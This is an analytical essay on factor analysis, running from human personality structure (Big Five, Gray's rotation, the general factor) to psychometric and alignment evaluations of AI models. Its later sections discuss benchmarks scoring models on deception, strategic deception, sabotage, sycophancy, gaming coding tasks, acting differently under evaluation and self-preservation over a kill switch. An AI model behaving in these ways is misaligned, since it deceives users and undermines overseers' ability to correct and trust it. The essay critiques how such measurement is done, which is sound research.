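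Unfamiliarity with questionnaires might explain this failure, since *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* describes a study of 19 countries in which a short Big Five test was more reliable where educational achievement was higher. But among the Tsimane, the five factors fitted no better for people who had been to school or spoke Spanish, nor did they fit better when spouses rated 430 people. When the researchers removed the reverse-scored items, they got factors that looked something like extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, the same three that recur across languages, but the overall fit was still poor.

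*Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache* (Bailey, Walker and colleagues, 2013) found that, as with the Tsimane, self-reports from 110 Ache people in Paraguay did not support the Big Five. For three of the five traits, self-reports did not correlate with other people's ratings. That suggests a measurement problem as much as a different personality structure, because we can learn little about which axes are correct from a trait that two raters cannot agree on.

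### The best case for the Big Five

The Big Five can be useful without being universal. Schwaba and colleagues, who use them throughout, call them a useful descriptive model and "not the ground truth". They point out that broad factors like these can describe nearly all personality traits, and that ratings by friends and family tend to give results similar to self-reports. Twin studies attribute about 30% to 60% of the differences in personality traits to genes, and usually almost nothing to growing up in the same household.

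Genetic influences on the five traits are also much the same across Western regions, age groups, questionnaires and types of rater. Genetic correlations across these categories average .86, though agreeableness is lower at .72. The traits predict health, wealth, work and relationships as strongly as any other measurable differences between people. For example, conscientious people visit the dentist more often and the emergency department less often.

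This is strong evidence that questionnaires measure something stable and important. It is much weaker evidence for five particular axes, because heritability does not depend on the angle in the simplest case. Suppose extraversion and neuroticism are uncorrelated, have separate genetic influences, and are each 40% heritable. If we turn the axes by an angle θ, the heritability of a new axis is

.40 cos²θ + .40 sin²θ = .40

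Every axis one could draw between them is equally heritable. Real traits fit this pattern less neatly, but Schwaba and colleagues report no consistent evidence that heritability estimated from DNA differs between personality traits.

Prediction can't determine the angle of the axes either. If a researcher predicts how long people live from all five scores, turning the axes doesn't change the accuracy, because the new scores contain the same information. Dropping an axis can reduce accuracy, so prediction helps decide how many traits to keep. The angle matters for convenience, because it is easier to tell a doctor that conscientious patients take their medication than to give a formula with five weights.

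### Gray's rotation

Eysenck's student Jeffrey Gray tried to choose the angle with evidence from outside questionnaires. Eysenck had found his axes statistically and then looked for their causes in the brain. He proposed that introverts have a more easily aroused cortex and so learn fears more readily. *J.A. Gray's Reinforcement Sensitivity Theory (RST) of Personality* (Pickering and Corr, 2008) describes several problems with Eysenck's theory. For instance, in experiments where people learned to associate two events, learning was often related to impulsivity and not to sociability, the core of extraversion.

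Gray worked in the opposite direction, first identifying systems in animals' brains using drugs, lesions and electrical stimulation, and then asking which human traits corresponded to them. Drugs that relieve anxiety in people changed how animals responded to signals of punishment and to the absence of an expected reward, but had little effect on responses to reward itself. Gray inferred that separate brain systems respond to punishment and reward, and that people differ in how sensitive each system is.

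He therefore proposed turning Eysenck's axes by about 30 degrees. The Psychologist describes the resulting anxiety axis as about two parts neuroticism to one part introversion. The other new axis, impulsivity, is mostly extraversion with some neuroticism. If N and E are standardised, uncorrelated scores on neuroticism and extraversion, a turn of exactly 30 degrees gives

anxiety = .87N − .50E  
impulsivity = .50N + .87E

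Someone one standard deviation above average on neuroticism and one below on extraversion would score 1.37 on anxiety and −.37 on impulsivity.

The two pairs of axes fit the questionnaires equally well, but a drug's effect looks different on each. Suppose a drug reduces sensitivity to punishment by one standard deviation and leaves sensitivity to reward alone. On Gray's axes, anxiety falls by 1 and impulsivity stays the same. On Eysenck's, neuroticism falls by .87 and extraversion rises by .50, and someone who regards these as separate causes has to explain why the drug always changes both in that ratio. If many drugs and lesions moved individuals along the same line, there would be more reason to treat that line as an axis than any other line through the data.

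Defining anxiety as whatever anti-anxiety drugs change risked being circular. The theory gained support when newer drugs, which act differently on the brain's chemistry, turned out to have the same effects on behaviour.

The drug evidence also concerned only one of the two axes. Gray placed the other at a right angle because he assumed that the two systems were independent. Pickering and Corr call his choice of impulsivity "entirely ad hoc". Gray had drawn a line from "anxious" to "carefree" on an old diagram of temperaments, and the line at right angles to it ran roughly from "thoughtful" to "impulsive". By the same geometry, he could have labelled its ends "careful" and "optimistic".

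Later evidence has counted more against the impulsivity axis than against the anxiety axis. By 2008 Pickering and Corr, who had earlier defended a version of impulsivity as the reward trait, thought the evidence favoured extraversion. That moves the reward axis back to roughly where Eysenck had extraversion. If anxiety remains 30 degrees from neuroticism, the anxiety and reward axes are no longer at right angles, and people's scores on them should correlate at −.50.

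Experiments with rats and cats showed that the punishment system also involved two kinds of defensive behaviour. When a cat was present, drugs for panic affected the rats' reactions, but drugs specific to anxiety did not. When a cat might be nearby, the rats cautiously assessed the risk, and anti-anxiety drugs did affect this behaviour. In 2000, Gray and Neil McNaughton therefore proposed separate systems for fear, which helps an animal leave danger, and anxiety, which arises when it has reasons both to approach and to stay away. Some researchers still place a broad sensitivity to punishment along a line from stable extraversion to neurotic introversion.

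Even if the sensitivities of the reward, fear and anxiety systems are independent, questionnaires may not reveal this. Pickering and Corr report simulations in which the reward system's average activity rose with its own sensitivity and fell with the other two, while the anxiety system's activity rose with all three. If, for simplicity, every influence is equally strong and the sensitivities are uncorrelated with equal variance, the activity of the reward and anxiety systems would correlate at −.33. If people answer questionnaires by thinking about how often they feel eager or worried, their answers will reflect this activity, so an analyst could find correlated traits where the underlying causes are independent.

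McNaughton and Corr (2014), in *Approach, avoidance, and their conflict*, conclude that factor analysis can determine the number of dimensions but not where the axes lie, and that researchers should anchor the axes with brain measurements. The history of Cattell and Eysenck suggests that even the number is less certain than this conclusion implies. McNaughton and Corr's best candidate for an anchor is a rhythm in the brain's electrical activity when a person's goals conflict. Anti-anxiety drugs reduce this rhythm, and it appears to be related mainly to what neuroticism and anxiety questionnaires have in common. Progress has been slow, with one such measure after more than 40 years, but Gray's approach did let experiments count against his axes, which no rotation criterion can do.

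### Do genes follow the five axes?

Genetic variants can serve a similar purpose to Gray's drugs. De la Fuente and colleagues checked whether variants affect scores on mental tests in proportion to the tests' loadings on g, and other researchers have done the same check on a 12-item neuroticism questionnaire.

According to Schwaba and colleagues, many variants had the expected proportional effects on the 12 items. Others were associated with worry, nervousness and tenseness but not with loneliness or guilt, so they seem to influence anxiety without acting through neuroticism as a whole. A similar analysis supported a broad factor of externalising behaviour, which covers problems of self-control. But variants near ADH1B, a gene involved in breaking down alcohol, were associated with problem drinking and not with the other behaviours.

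These results support broad factors, but they fit both Eysenck's axes and Gray's. A variant that raised Gray's anxiety by a small amount would raise neuroticism by .87 of that amount. If the 12 items depend only on neuroticism, their scores would rise in proportion to their loadings on it, and the variant would pass the test. To tell the two sets of axes apart, researchers would also need to examine extraversion, which the variant should lower by .50 of the same amount. If many variants changed the two traits in this ratio, that would be evidence for Gray's angle.

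Most genetic studies take the five axes as given and look for variants associated with each. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits*, using samples of 237,390 to 682,688 people, found 208 regions of the genome associated with neuroticism, 14 with extraversion, seven with openness, three with agreeableness and two with conscientiousness. A study that scored people on Gray's axes would presumably have found regions for those too. Genes can also be associated with more than one axis. Schwaba and colleagues note that variants in and around FOXP2 are associated with all of the Big Five except openness.

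*The big five personality traits* (2014) uses twins to test all five axes at once, with the same logic as the study of whether g is a cause or a summary. If a trait causes people's answers to its items, genes and environments should affect those items in the same proportions. The analysis found five factors in the genetic influences and five in the environmental ones, but the proportions differed between items of the same trait. Five dimensions can therefore recur at the genetic level even though genes do not affect behaviour only through the five traits.

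### The general factor of personality

Some psychologists put a single factor above the Big Five, as Carroll put g above the broad abilities. They can because scores on the five traits are usually somewhat correlated. People who are emotionally stable tend to describe themselves as more sociable, open, agreeable and conscientious.

The 2025 twin study *The etiological relationship between the general factors of psychopathology and personality* gives the general factor loadings of .71 for extraversion, .65 for openness, .53 for conscientiousness, .25 for agreeableness and −.55 for neuroticism. It reports that the factor explains 44% of the variance in the five traits. But the squares of these loadings average .31, so the factor accounts for about 31%. The 44% figure is probably for the first principal component, which also captures variance that the traits don't share.

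If we reverse neuroticism so that a high score means stability, all five loadings are positive, and the general factor runs from socially undesirable to desirable. Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu (2021), in *Is there a Meaningful General Factor of Personality?*, give two explanations for this factor. People who score high on it may really be better at dealing with others, or it may be an artefact of measurement, for example because some people describe themselves more favourably than others whatever the question. Both explanations predict positive correlations among the five traits, so we can't decide between them from the correlations alone.

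Ratings by other people are more useful evidence. In *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?*, van der Linden, Dunkel and colleagues (2018) looked for the general factor among the Tsimane. People's scores on it correlated with ratings of their social engagement and overlapped with scores based on their spouses' ratings of them. The researchers take this as support for a real trait of social effectiveness. A habit of praising oneself on questionnaires would not, on its own, make a spouse's ratings more favourable.

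But agreement between spouses doesn't rule out an artefact, since a husband and wife may think well of each other or share the same beliefs about which traits go together. Revelle and Wilt (2009), in *Is there a general factor of personality?*, conclude "Probably not". Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, criticises psychologists more broadly for treating hierarchies of factors as real without checking whether they are useful. The case for a general factor would be stronger if it predicted behaviour that neither the person nor the spouse had rated, and did so better than the five separate traits.

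## When the structure lies in the rater or the questionnaire

In 1966, Frank Passini and Warren Norman asked university students to rate people they had sat with for less than 15 minutes and never spoken to. The students used the 20 scales from Norman's 1963 study, and their ratings produced much the same five factors he had found among people who knew one another well.

The students could see one another's clothes, posture and expressions, which is too little to judge 20 traits separately. They probably also relied on beliefs about which traits go together. Someone who guesses from a smile that a stranger is talkative will probably also guess that the stranger is sociable. If all the raters share such beliefs, their ratings of different traits will correlate in the same way whoever they are looking at.

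### Word meanings and halos

The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade turned this idea into the systematic distortion hypothesis, which holds that when people rate others from memory, the correlations between traits mostly reflect how similar the trait words are in meaning. In 1965, D'Andrade had people judge the similarity of the words on Norman's scales without rating anyone, and these judgements also gave roughly the same five factors. Shweder and D'Andrade later compared ratings from memory with records observers made on the spot. The correlations between the ratings resembled the similarities in meaning much more closely than they resembled the correlations in the records.

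Critics replied that words may have become similar in meaning because the behaviours they describe really occur together. In 1984, Daniel Romer and William Revelle also objected to how the observers had recorded behaviour. If an observer has to put each act into a single category, an act that is both friendly and helpful is recorded as only one of them, and the correlation between the two disappears from the record.

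The best reply is that raters agree about individuals. Shared word meanings can explain why all raters produce the same correlations between traits, but not why two raters agree that Anna is friendlier than Ben. McCrae and Costa (1987), in *Validation of the five-factor model of personality across instruments and observers*, analysed 738 ratings of 275 adults by people who knew them. Correlations between raters ranged from .30 to .65, and those between the average rating and the person's self-report from .25 to .62. Ratings can also track counts of behaviour, as Debbie Moskowitz and Conrad Schwarz found in 1982 for dominance and dependency in preschool children, once they had averaged over enough observations and raters.

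So ratings reflect the people rated as well as the raters' vocabulary. But agreement about who is friendlier does not show that friendliness and helpfulness belong on the same axis. The raters may each have noticed something true about Anna and then added the same assumptions.

Raters can also create correlations through the halo effect, in which an overall impression of someone influences the rater's judgement of specific traits. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character correlated more highly than he thought plausible. Suppose flattery and refusal are unrelated across AI models, and a judge's grade for each behaviour is its true level (variance 1) plus the judge's general impression of the model (variance .5). The two grades will then correlate at .5 / 1.5 = .33. An analyst could mistake this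 correlation for a general tendency in the models, which is a risk whenever a single language model grades every behaviour, as in Petrova and Burden's benchmark.

### Human questionnaires given to AI models

An AI model that answers a questionnaire about itself is both the rater and the one rated. Many researchers have given models questionnaires designed for humans, so we can check whether the factors found in human answers reappear in the models' answers.

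In *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*, Münker (2025) had six open models each answer a 32-item questionnaire 1,000 times. The questionnaire measures four styles of humour, such as laughing with friends and making fun of others. He calculated the 496 correlations between items for each model, then compared the sets of correlations using cosine similarity. Ten random subsamples of human participants had an average similarity of .82 to one another. The models' similarities to the full human sample ranged from −.07 to .16, and none of the models reproduced the four humour styles.

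The study's design made this seemingly dramatic failure likely. The rows were 1,000 runs of the same model, differing only through random sampling of its answers. Münker asked about each item separately and showed the model only its previous five questions and answers. So the study mainly shows that repeated runs of one model are a poor substitute for a sample of people.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, compares 56 different models instead. Earlier work, such as *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, had found that models tend to agree with items in ways that are very unusual for humans. Meyer and colleagues measured how much of the difference between models comes from answering habits like this. Suppose t is a model's position on a trait and b is its habit of giving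 high or low answers, both measured from the midpoint of the scale. Its average answer is t + b on ordinary items and −t + b on reversed ones. If t and b are unrelated across models, and r is the correlation between the two averages, then

share of variance due to the answering habit = (1 + r) / 2

For neuroticism, the correlations of −.82 in humans and +.68 in language models give shares of 9% and 84%. Across the Big Five, the shares were 9% to 16% in humans and 81% to 90% in models.

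The habit also makes questionnaires look reliable. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 measures of personality and risk-taking, including behavioural tasks in which a model chooses between gambles. When nearly all of a measure's items pointed in the same direction, Cronbach's alpha was between .85 and .96. When half were reversed, the average correlation between items was about zero. Some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones, so eagerness to please doesn't explain the habit. The ten proprietary models showed it about half as much as the open ones, but still more than the average human.

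Stable answers are therefore weak evidence of a trait. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) finds coherent and fairly stable profiles in language models, but treats checking them against behaviour as outside its scope. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) claims more cautiously that such profiles contain stable information about which model is answering. It also finds that models are harder to recognise across languages than within one. An answering habit could identify a model in this way without revealing anything about its personality.

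### A questionnaire written for AI models

Questionnaires written for people may also fail because they include items about things a model doesn't do, such as going to parties. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the independent researcher Juan Manuel Contreras avoided this problem by writing 300 items about things that language models do. There were 240 statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I tend to end responses with a caveat or disclaimer." The other 60 items described a situation and offered four possible responses. He gave every item 30 times to each of 25 models from 17 developers, each time in a new conversation.

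The factor analysis used only the 240 statements and gave five factors:

- Responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with them.
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- Guardedness: caution, and refusing ambiguous requests.
- Boldness: originality and willingness to give opinions.
- Verbosity: unrequested background, disclaimers and offers of further help.

When Contreras compared the first 15 runs with the last 15, the factors had congruences of .957 to .976, above the usual threshold for treating factors as the same. Cronbach's alpha was at least .930 for all five factors.

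But both halves contained the same 25 models answering the same statements. High congruence shows that the models answer consistently, which they could do whether a factor reflected a disposition or an answering habit. Leaving out one developer at a time is a harder test. Most factors passed it, but without OpenAI's four models the congruence for verbosity fell to .611, even after Contreras rotated the new axes to match the old ones.

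The number of factors was also a choice. Contreras had preregistered parallel analysis, which compares the results with those from random data, and it indicated 19 factors. He judged most of these to be minor artifacts of the method and instead compared solutions with five to nine factors. He chose five because that solution kept the most items, replicated best and was the easiest to interpret. Those reasons are reasonable, and he reports the change, but another analyst could have defended a different number. The five factors account for 31% of the variance in the statements, and only 100 of the 240 statements met his rules for inclusion.

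The five-factor model fitted the second half of the runs poorly. Even when Contreras let every statement load on every factor, the CFI was .646, and his plan required more than .90. The RMSEA of .072 did meet his standard. He relies on congruence instead of fit, but the loadings can recur almost exactly even when the five factors leave many of the correlations unexplained.

The direction of the statements is a bigger problem. Contreras wrote about half of them in reverse, but once he had sorted them into factors, all the retained statements in each factor, 100 in total, counted in the same direction. A model scores high on responsiveness by disagreeing with all 29 of that factor's statements, and high on boldness by agreeing with all ten.

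Some of the statements nearly contradict each other. A highly responsive model disagrees with the statements that it treats instructions as a starting point and that it follows them exactly. A very bold model agrees that it states things plainly without qualification and that it adds reminders that individual situations differ.

A general habit of agreeing would raise a model's scores on boldness, guardedness and verbosity and lower its scores on responsiveness and deference. The three strongest correlations across the 25 models have the signs this predicts: −.64 between deference and guardedness, −.63 between responsiveness and boldness, and .43 between responsiveness and deference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were more inclined than the average model to disagree on all five scales, while Mistral Large 3 and MiMo V2 Pro were more inclined to agree on all five. But one habit can't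 account for five factors, and the remaining correlations are weak. Contreras warns that agreement may inflate his reliability figures. Judging by Meyer and colleagues' results, alphas above .93 are about what to expect from scales whose items all point in one direction, whether or not the scales measure a trait.

Contreras wrote the 60 situations to cover the same twelve tendencies as the statements, so a model with cautious self-ratings should also have chosen cautious responses in the situations. Instead, the two kinds of item ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.067.

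### What models report and what they do

Contreras also tested whether the self-reports predicted behaviour. He wrote 20 ordinary requests, four for each factor, and collected five answers to each from every model, 2,500 in all. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these answers, and three language models judged all of them, except those from their own developer's models. The correlations across the 25 models were as follows:

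| Factor | Self-report and humans | Self-report and LLM judges | Humans and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

Humans and LLM judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves hardly matched the human ratings. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while humans rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded than average.

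Errors in the human ratings lower these correlations, so Contreras corrected for them, as Spearman did with his school rankings. Four of the five correlations remained between −.18 and .26. The correlation for verbosity rose to .71, but with 25 models even the uncorrected value is uncertain (95% interval −.18 to .70). Models that called themselves verbose did not write noticeably longer answers (r = .12).

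The test may not measure some of the factors fairly. For example, the guardedness ratings came from all 20 requests, including one about when the Roman Empire fell, which gives a model little reason to be cautious. On the four requests written to test caution, self-reported guardedness correlated with the human ratings at .35, though with so few ratings, the true figure could be about zero or above .60. On the four requests written to test responsiveness, the correlation was −.42. The average of .09 is good evidence against using this questionnaire as a general guide to behaviour, but weaker evidence that models can't describe any particular behaviour.

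On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions matched ratings by LLM judges better than they matched ratings by humans. The difference is barely significant (p = .04), and Contreras did not correct for testing several factors. The difference remained after he controlled for answer length and formatting. He suggests that judges and models may have learned the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. If so, a researcher who checked self-reports only against LLM judges would find support for a factor that describes a shared way of talking.

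Questionnaires written for humans predict model behaviour no better. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-control, then tested their risk-taking in a card game, implicit bias, honesty and sycophancy. They measured sycophancy by whether a model changed its view of a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in humans, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

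They also compared six models before and after the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions. Training made the answers more stable and the correlations between traits more human-like. But telling a model to play an agreeable character greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness and had almost no effect on its sycophancy, so questionnaire answers can become more coherent without becoming a better guide to behaviour. The sycophancy result is hard to generalise, because *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* found a strong link between agreeableness and sycophancy when Llama 3.1 8B played different characters.

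Researchers at Google rewrote questionnaire statements as realistic situations and tested 25 models on them (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026, *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*). In each situation, a user asks for advice on a choice between two actions, one of which expresses the trait the statement measures. The model answers freely, and an LLM judge decides which action it recommended. Models often reported low impulsiveness but leaned towards impulsive advice, such as taking a time-limited offer before checking the practical details.

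Self-reports could still be useful for comparing models despite a gap like this. If every model understated its impulsiveness by the same amount, the self-reports would still rank them correctly. Taubenfeld and colleagues also report inconsistencies within each trait, but give no correlation. Their situations also test the advice a model gives to others, which may differ from how it acts when it makes the decision itself.

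Answers to more specific questions can predict behaviour better. Broad traits predict single behaviours poorly in humans too, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore asked models about the exact task they were about to do, for instance whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. Within one conversation, these answers correlated with behaviour at .40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, compared with .06 to .07 for the best Big Five traits. For sycophancy, the correlation was .47 within a conversation but collapsed when the question and the task were in separate conversations, so the models had probably been following their own earlier answers.

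### Designs that separate the model from the measure

A factor can thus recur almost perfectly and still describe how models talk about themselves, or how judges use words, rather than how models behave. Repeating the same questionnaire or collecting more grades from the same judge will not reveal this. The evaluator has to measure in a different way and check whether the correlations remain.

The simplest change to a questionnaire is to balance the wording of the items within each final factor, not just across the original list. In a behavioural test with two options, the option that expresses the trait should come first half the time. If a factor disappears once the items are balanced, it reflected an answering habit.

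When behaviour is graded, different judges can grade different behaviours, using separate conversations. In the halo example, if one judge grades flattery and another grades refusal, the false correlation of .33 falls to zero when their impressions of the models are unrelated, but only to .27 when their impressions correlate at .8. Language models trained on similar data may well share impressions, so at least one judge should be human. LLM judges may also be unable to make fine distinctions. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) calls their numerical scores unreliable at fine resolution and uses a judge only to sort answers into three groups.

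Passini and Norman's study suggests another control, in which an evaluator shows the judge only a model's name, or an exchange too short to reveal the behaviours, and asks for the usual grades. If the familiar factors appear anyway, the judge can produce them without evidence of how the models behave. The evaluator would then need to show that the full transcripts add something, for example that independent judges who read them agree much more about which models flatter and which refuse than judges who don't.

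A program can measure some behaviours without a judge, for example by counting words or recording whether a model abandons a correct answer, but these measures also need checking. Contreras tried to measure refusal by counting phrases such as "I can't" and suggestions to consult a doctor, and models with higher counts tended to get lower guardedness ratings from humans (r = −.42). His requests rarely called for outright refusal, so the program was probably counting polite deflections.

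## Correlations across AI models: one general factor or many separate behaviours

Two studies from 2026 compared many behaviours across many AI models and got very different results. In February, Petrova and Burden reported that nearly all of their 37 behaviours rise and fall together. They concluded that alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it, has a general factor like the one in human intelligence. In June, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 33 alignment evaluations across OpenAI's own models and found that they were barely correlated on average.

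| | 24 models from nine developers | 13 models from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | 37 behaviours | 33 evaluations |
| Average correlation | .54 | .107 |
| Variance explained by the first component | 60.2% | 28.2% |
| The same figure for unrelated scores | usually below 14.4% | 15.3% to 20.8% |

Chance alone explains neither result. In the first study, 95.3% of the correlations are positive. The average correlation in the second is small, but when Jagadeesh and colleagues shuffled the scores among the models 10,000 times, the average for the shuffled scores was nearly always between −.019 and .029.

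The studies differ in both their tests and their models, and either or both could explain the gap between .54 and .107. Petrova and Burden built a single benchmark and had one language model, Claude Opus 4.5, grade every answer. OpenAI's 33 evaluations came from many teams and had different formats and graders. They include text-adventure games that reward harmful choices, programming tasks that a model can cheat on, and questions it should decline to answer. Petrova and Burden also covered models from nine developers, while the other study covered only one developer.

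### One judge and one kind of scenario

A judge's general impression of a model can create correlations between unrelated behaviours, as the halo example showed. For a halo alone to produce a correlation of .54, the variance of the judge's impressions would have to be 1.17 times that of the behaviours, since 1.17 / 2.17 = .54. Petrova and Burden's checks make such a large halo unlikely. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro regraded about 450 transcripts, and their scores correlated with Claude's at .77 and .72. Human ratings of 50 transcripts correlated with Claude's at .84. Claude rated Claude models .34 points above the others, but the two outside judges also rated them higher, by .39 and .35 points.

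A less reassuring check compared which specific good and bad behaviours the human raters and Claude marked in each transcript. Their overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was .69 for the good behaviours and only .11 for the bad ones. So they mostly agreed on how good an answer was, but rarely on what was wrong with it. If a sycophancy grade partly reflects any fault the judge notices, sycophancy grades will correlate with other grades for that reason alone.

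Some of the columns also overlap by design. Three cover deception (deception, deception resistance and strategic deception), two cover privacy and two cover long-horizon sabotage. In many scenarios, a user keeps pushing the model towards something it shouldn't do. In one, the user starts with password tips and ends by asking how to get into someone else's account. In another, the founder of a company that loses $90 per customer tries to talk the model out of its criticism by mentioning famous investors. A model that resists persistent users would do well in both. The general component may therefore be partly resistance to pressure, which the benchmark was built to test.

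The lowest loadings are hard to interpret because some tests were too easy. Scores for evaluation awareness (behaving properly when a test is obvious) ranged only from 4.40 to 5.00, and its loading is .37. Scores for accepting correction ranged from 4.22 to 4.94, with a loading of .47. Scores for strategic deception ranged much more widely, from 1.28 to 4.96, with a loading of .96. When nearly every model gets top marks, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate with other scores, so a low loading on such a test is not evidence of a separate disposition.

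Self-preservation is the only behaviour with a negative loading, −.113. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that models with better general alignment are less self-preserving. But their rubric gives a 5 to the model that most clearly supports human control, so a negative loading would mean that better-aligned models are more self-preserving. With 24 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about .40 to be distinguishable from zero, and self-preservation's most negative correlation with any other behaviour is −.26, so the data show no clear relation in either direction. The format may also affect the result, since the example they give asks for an opinion on whether the model would want its kill switch removed, while most of the other scenarios put the model under pressure to do something.

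### Differences between companies

Differences between developers probably account for more of the gap than the judge does. Petrova and Burden's overall scores range from 4.33 to 4.66 for the three Claude models and from 2.92 to 3.16 for the three Mistral models. These six models account for two-thirds of the variance in overall scores. Grouping all the models by developer accounts for 85% of the variance, whereas random groups of the same sizes would account for about 35%.

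These figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly behaviours correlate among models from the same company. If 37 standardised behaviours correlate at .54 on average, their mean has a variance of about .55. Differences between companies account for about 76% of that variance, or .42, after a correction for chance. If we make the simplifying assumption that companies differ by the same amount on every behaviour, these differences account for .42 of each behaviour's variance and .42 of the .54 correlation between behaviours. Removing them leaves a covariance of .12 and a variance of .58, so two behaviours correlate at .12 / .58, or about .2, among models from the same company.

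That is much closer to OpenAI's .107 than to .54. The assumption behind it is crude, since companies surely differ more on some behaviours than on others. But the result suggests that the two studies may hardly disagree, because one compared companies and the other compared models within a company.

A real general factor could also nearly vanish within a single company, so its near absence there doesn't show that it is an illusion. Suppose a general disposition accounts for 54% of the variance in every behaviour across the industry. If its variance among OpenAI's models is only a tenth as large, the correlation between behaviours falls to .054 / (.054 + .46) = .105. OpenAI's models probably do span a narrow range. Versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini appear in both studies, and in the first they are .25 points apart, while the best and worst models are 1.74 apart.

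At least two explanations fit both tables. AI models may have a general disposition to behave well, which some companies have trained further than others. Or the dispositions may be separate, and companies that work hard on one also work hard on the rest. Petrova and Burden acknowledge the second possibility among their limitations. Elsewhere they suggest that developers may not need to work on each behaviour separately, because training one could improve others. That would follow only from the first explanation.

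Models from one developer resemble each other, so 24 models also provide less information than 24 independent ones would. The chance figure of 14.4% in the table assumes independence. If each developer counted as a single observation, unrelated scores could produce a first component of about 27%. The observed 60.2% is still far higher, so the correlations between companies are real. OpenAI's chance range has the same problem, because the 13 models include close relatives such as GPT-5.2 and its programming version, GPT-5.2 Codex. Shuffling each evaluation's scores separately removes any similarity between related models, so the true range is probably wider than 15.3% to 20.8%.

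### Is it just capability?

A more capable model may behave better simply because it understands the situation. Among the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Petrova and Burden found that capability correlates at .72 with their general component, so it accounts for 52% of the component's variance. If capability is related to the behaviours only through this component, controlling for capability would lower the average correlation between behaviours from .54 to about .36.

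Jagadeesh and colleagues controlled for capability directly, using the average score on three tests in science, mathematics and programming. Their average correlation fell from .107 to .063. Capability therefore explains some of the correlation in both studies but little of the gap between them. Capability is also hard to separate from the developer, since the developers with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety.

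Research on general factors in AI started with capability, and its problems carry over to behaviour. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. A general factor explained 66% of the variance in 12 tests, more than is usual in humans. A 2023 study with only 29 models but 27 tasks found three factors instead of one.

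Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, report an even larger general factor, which explains 75% of the variance in ten popular benchmarks across 156 models. But when they gave ten models a test of abstract reasoning with images, the scores correlated at only .09 with the models' average on the standard benchmarks. A factor can therefore be general across common benchmarks without capturing an ability that those benchmarks don't test.

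Model size may explain much of this general factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 19 tasks whose scores correlated at .64 on average, and at .48 after he removed the effect of size. A dominant factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and he considers it a stand-in for size. He then included size in his statistical model and rescaled the scores so that differences near 0% and 100% count for more. The dominant factor split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But almost the same split appeared when he rescaled the scores and left size out, so the rescaling was responsible. The 60.2% may also depend on the grading scale, because the grades run from 1 to 5 and pile up near the top.

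A general factor can also reflect progress over time. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed models released between 2019 and 2025 together. The first component explained more than 90% of the variance in four benchmarks, largely because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. On a set of five benchmarks, removing the trend over time lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%. The behaviour studies also cover several generations of models, so general progress may explain some of their correlations.

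Krakauer also argues that the general factor has been weakening as developers build models that specialise in reasoning. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among the four released from September 2024 onwards. With random scores for four models on four benchmarks, the first component would still explain roughly 60% of the variance, so this drop is weak evidence of specialisation. Krakauer concedes that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

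In the largest of these studies, *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used more than 4,000 leaderboard entries, but many were adjusted, merged or compressed versions of a few original models. They warn that treating such entries as independent makes results look more precise than they are and biases the factors towards the largest model families. Who uploaded a model explained about 9% of the variance in benchmark scores, compared with 4% for its architecture.

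Hardy and colleagues compared six factor structures for the questions in six benchmarks and preferred the bifactor structure, which has a general factor and one group factor per benchmark. It predicted held-out answers well, but a structure with six unrelated factors and no general one did equally well on one of the two measures and almost as well on the other. The more flexible structures also still fit well after they shuffled the questions among the benchmarks, a sign of the fitting propensity described earlier. So the structure of AI capability is still unsettled even with data from thousands of models, and the studies of behaviour cover only 24 and 13 models.

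### OpenAI's component is uneven

A first component can be large without being general. Suppose p measures all correlate equally at r. The first component then gives them equal weight, and its share of the variance is

share = [1 + (p − 1)r] / p

For the 37 behaviours, this gives (1 + 36 × .54) / 37 = 55%, close to the 60.2% that Petrova and Burden found. Their component is similar to a plain average of all the behaviours. For OpenAI's 33 evaluations, it gives (1 + 32 × .107) / 33 = 13%, less than half the actual 28.2%.

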